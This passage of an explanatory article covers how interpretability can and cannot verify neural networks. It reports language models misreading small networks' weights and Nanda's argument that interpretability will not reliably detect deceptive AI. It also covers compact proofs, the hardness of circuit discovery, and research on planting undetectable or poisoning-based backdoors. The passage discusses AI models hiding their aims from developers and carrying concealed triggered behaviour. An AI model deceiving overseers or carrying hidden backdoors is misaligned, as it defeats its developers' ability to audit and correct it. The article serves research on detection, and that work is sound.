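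To look for deeper understanding, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had designed. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them by standing still. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs. An earlier network, trained for less time, had used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But its reading was wrong about how the player hits moles. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and the network as avoiding standing still. Someone who relied on this reading to stop the network from hitting moles would have changed the wrong action.

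Astra did slightly better on a game in which the player stays in the middle row and shoots up or down. In one run out of three, it noticed that the "up" and "down" actions had strong weights although the player never left its row, and inferred that these actions fired at targets. Astra reached this inference by reasoning about what the weights do, but gave it only 64% confidence and missed it in the other two runs.

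Ahmed found a similar mixture of sound arithmetic and guesswork in Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights and gave Claude all the numbers as text, without tools or any description of the images. When training had stopped after three updates, Claude worked out from the stored running averages that there had been about three. It also found a pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs.

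Claude named the outputs largely from memory. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to different outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but it labelled the individual outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order. For example, it labelled output 2 "bird" when that output now stood for "aeroplane", so an edit meant to remove birds would have removed aeroplanes. Claude also described a 99.57%-accurate network trained on satellite images as one trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals. Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed did not test Astra or any edits.

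Smaller open models can also do some of this. Willison got Qwen3.8-27B to interpret one of the MIT group's examples on a laptop. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each of the four game-playing networks, and it named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 with shuffled weights. It was getting some real information from the weights, but most of its answers were wrong. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a much larger open model, was right 11 times out of 12.

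Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably gained its abilities only because it had been trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. The logs of its work on small language models fit this explanation. According to Goworek and colleagues, Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the attention heads that copy earlier text. Elhage and colleagues had already published this method, and the prompts never mentioned it. Neel Nanda likewise thought that Astra did familiar interpretability research surprisingly well.

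A borrowed method can still produce a correct reading, so borrowing one does not count against any particular edit. But it does give less reason to expect the same success where no published method exists, and people have not yet worked out how to read most of a large language model. The networks in the MIT group's experiments were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

### Describing a change in words

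Some researchers train models specifically to interpret weights, and Ahmed describes two such projects. One, *Weight Oracles*, trains language models to read raw weights in stages of increasing difficulty and uses ordinary code for the steps that involve no weights. Its models reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers on examples held back from training. But simulating a network means predicting its output, which a model can do without explaining what the network's parts are for.

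*Diff Interpretation Tuning* describes how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. It fine-tunes many copies of a model in known ways, pairs each change in the weights with a description in words, and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on these pairs. Another fine-tuned copy of the same model, with the adapter added, then describes its own new behaviour when asked what has changed. The method has worked in two early demonstrations, one on hidden behaviours and one on newly learned facts.

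The description comes from running the altered model, so it does not reveal which weights to change. It could still help to check an edit, because it might mention a side effect that nobody had thought to test for. But an adapter trained only on the results of fine-tuning might fail on an edit made by hand, so its developers would need to train it on such edits too.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a way to read the changes that training makes to a network's weights. They decompose the weights into pieces, each a direction in the space of possible weights, so a researcher can calculate how much a training step strengthens or weakens each piece and how much of the step lies outside all of them. They also suggest decomposing the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Gradient descent would then find the edit, which it currently does better than people, and people would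 read the result before deciding whether to keep it. Nobody has yet tested how many unwanted changes they would catch.

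## Whether reading weights can show that a behaviour is absent

People read a specification partly to learn what a system will not do. A bank wants to know that its software never pays the same cheque twice, and a language model's developer wants to know that the model never deceives users. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes the usual standard for critical software, which is that engineers can "review all the paths through the code" or formally verify it.

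One example is enough to show that a behaviour exists, but showing that it is absent means ruling it out for every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, which is too many to test them all. If a behaviour appears on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Weights can sometimes show that a behaviour is absent without any testing. The distance network's output can't be negative for any of its infinitely many possible inputs, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and both outgoing weights are positive. But this argument depends on having examined every part of the network. If there were also a third neuron, relu(x1 − 1,000), with an outgoing weight of −1, the descriptions of neurons 1 and 2 would still be correct, but the output for inputs 1,500 and 1,400 would be 100 − 500 = −400.

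### The hope for a complete inventory

If someone knew what every part of a network does and how the parts combine, they could check that nothing in it produces an unwanted behaviour. Alignment researchers sometimes call this enumerative safety. Amodei hopes that looking inside models might allow developers to "systematically block all jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. At present, developers learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical, near-perfect "brain scan" that constantly checks a model for deception while people use it. The scan would only need to recognise deception when it happened, which is easier than proving in advance that it never will.

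Showing that a behaviour is absent requires understanding the whole network, so Cammarata's hope of doing so matters most here. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata writes that as the map of a network fills in, "every explanation is tightly constrained by everything around it".

However, Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B left 2 to 4% of neuron poles unexplained. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The mechanism for closing a bracket in a much smaller model had about 150 pieces, so the unexplained poles could contain many mechanisms. Olah has warned that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

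### Nanda's case against relying on it

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, criticises an argument he used to accept. According to this argument, only interpretability can show whether an AI is honest, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. Nanda thinks this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also make errors and miss things. To prove that a model has no circuits for deception, researchers would have to know that they had overlooked nothing. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

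Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is not very confident in this forecast, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems might achieve as interpretability researchers. That reason for doubt is stronger now that language models can read and write the weights of small networks.

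Later that year, Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post about the interview, quotes him as saying he no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that his team had stopped pursuing complete understanding and turned to work it could test on current models.

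Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons also applies to showing that a behaviour is absent. In his example, which Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Suppose a model takes a harmful action only when the action's score exceeds 5, and each neuron adds 3. Both labels are correct, and neither neuron triggers the action alone. When both fire, the score reaches 6 and the model acts, although no third neuron represents the combination.

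A reader could find this by adding the two weights, but only if they thought to check that pair for that action. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three. A shortcut is to add up everything that could raise the score and see whether the total can exceed 5. In a large network it almost certainly can, because the total includes neurons that never fire together. The reader would then have to prove which combinations can't occur, and neuron labels don't provide that proof.

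In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the parts they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another commenter replied that the exact values of activations could carry information that the labels miss, and that nobody knows what might emerge from combining "many things that individually make sense". A third estimated that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. The proposal would also make models perform worse today, since Bushnaq and colleagues' small model predicted text noticeably worse when it ran only on the pieces marked as important.

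Another commenter thought that developers need much less than a full inventory. On this view, a nearly aligned AI will either help make its successors more aligned or hide its aims from its developers, so interpretability only has to show whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. This assumes that those are the only two outcomes.

### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

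In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a network's weights to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The 16,777,216 possible inputs are few enough to test them all, and the networks answer 99.92% correctly on average.

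Each proof combines a program that calculates a figure from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network with this design, the figure cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
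| Splitting the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| The full account of how the network works | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that the network must be right on an input if it is right on every such sequence that uses only the input's own numbers and has the same largest and last number. The third proof also uses the fact that the network gives little attention to small numbers. It assumes the worst case for all numbers well below the largest instead of checking each one separately.

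More understanding therefore made the proofs shorter, but it weakened their guarantees because it was incomplete. A proof has to assume that whatever it doesn't explain does as much damage as possible, much like the adversary in VPD. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the simplified account more closely, so the guarantee can also be used to test that account.

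These guarantees do little to show that a behaviour is absent. The second proof leaves open whether the network is wrong on about 790,000 inputs, and the third leaves open about 5 million. A network that failed on 1,000 particular inputs could still satisfy both. Gross and colleagues note that their approach can cover any aspect of performance that someone can formally specify, but nobody has a definition of "never deceives its user" comparable to the simple one for "picks the largest number".

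Small errors are another obstacle. Suppose a proof simplifies one layer, introducing an error of 0.001, and can show only that each later layer at most triples it. After ten more layers, the proven limit on the error is about 59, even if the actual error stays near 0.001. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer. When they simplified four matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the guarantee became worthless. In another case, a cruder way of bounding the errors reduced the guarantee from 63% correct answers to about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

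### What later proofs cover

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee with little computation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as finding the result of two successive shuffles. For a substantial fraction of these networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. This is a better result than short proofs gave for the largest-number task, but combining group elements is still a small problem with exact rules.

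Researchers have proved narrower claims about larger networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automatically finds circuits in image networks with guarantees that hold for every input in a continuous region, which sampling alone could not provide. The guarantees don't cover inputs outside that region.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied formal verification to language models one layer at a time. They checked whether the features that sparse autoencoders and transcoders show for a sentence stay the same when synonyms replace its words. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the most fragile they tested, replacing a single word changed nearly half of the 20 most active features on average.

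Ladner and Althoff proved that 2 or 3 of the top 20 features in one layer of GPT-2 would survive every allowed replacement, but they could not prove this for the rest. More may survive. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token after 21% of the single-word replacements. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven upper bound on its error by about 90%, but hardly increased the number of features guaranteed to survive. A proof about a language model's behaviour would require following a set of inputs through the whole model, which their verifiers can't yet do.

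### Why circuits are hard to find

Even the search for a circuit can be infeasible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how quickly such searches get harder as networks grow. One problem they studied is deciding whether a network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network on one particular input.

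Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 neurons from 100, and about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit then means accounting for every input. The problem remains hard even if the number of layers is limited, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

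A failed search for a deception circuit is weak evidence that there is none, unless the search was exhaustive. It is easy to find neurons that fire on one set of examples and not on another, because a program can check each neuron separately. It is also feasible to prove that no combination of neurons in a small group changes a given output when removed, because a group of 20 has only about a million combinations. For larger groups, this is hard in general.

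Adolfi and colleagues' results concern the worst case among all possible multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, as Cammarata's account would suggest. Adolfi and colleagues accept this is possible, but think the evidence so far is against it. They also found easier versions of the problem, such as finding a circuit that has at least one necessary neuron but may also contain unnecessary ones.

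### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Reading becomes harder if whoever trained the network is hiding something. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can in some networks plant behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. Their full-access results covered networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended undetectability to a class of deep networks.

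The theorem rules out a fast, general test that could clear any network. For the kinds of network it covers, such a test can't clear even the honestly trained ones, because passing those and rejecting tampered ones would mean telling the two apart, which the theorem proves no efficient method can do. Someone who wants assurance about such a network needs evidence of how it was made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer might prove that it followed an agreed procedure, although this would take considerably more computation than training alone.

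The theorem implies much less about networks trained in the ordinary way, because it assumes that someone deliberately hides the behaviour, whereas gradient descent only lowers the loss. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour, or that deception a model learned would be impossible to find. Neither paper's construction covers transformers trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their results extend to other popular training methods.

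An honest developer may still train on data that someone else has tampered with. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this gives an attacker less power to hide a behaviour. If the rule for triggering the behaviour enters training only through the labels on examples, a defender with the full weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule, because the defender can repeat the training that taught it to the network. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no hidden behaviour that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples that trigger the behaviour, so the method can't help someone who has found none and wants to know whether any exist.
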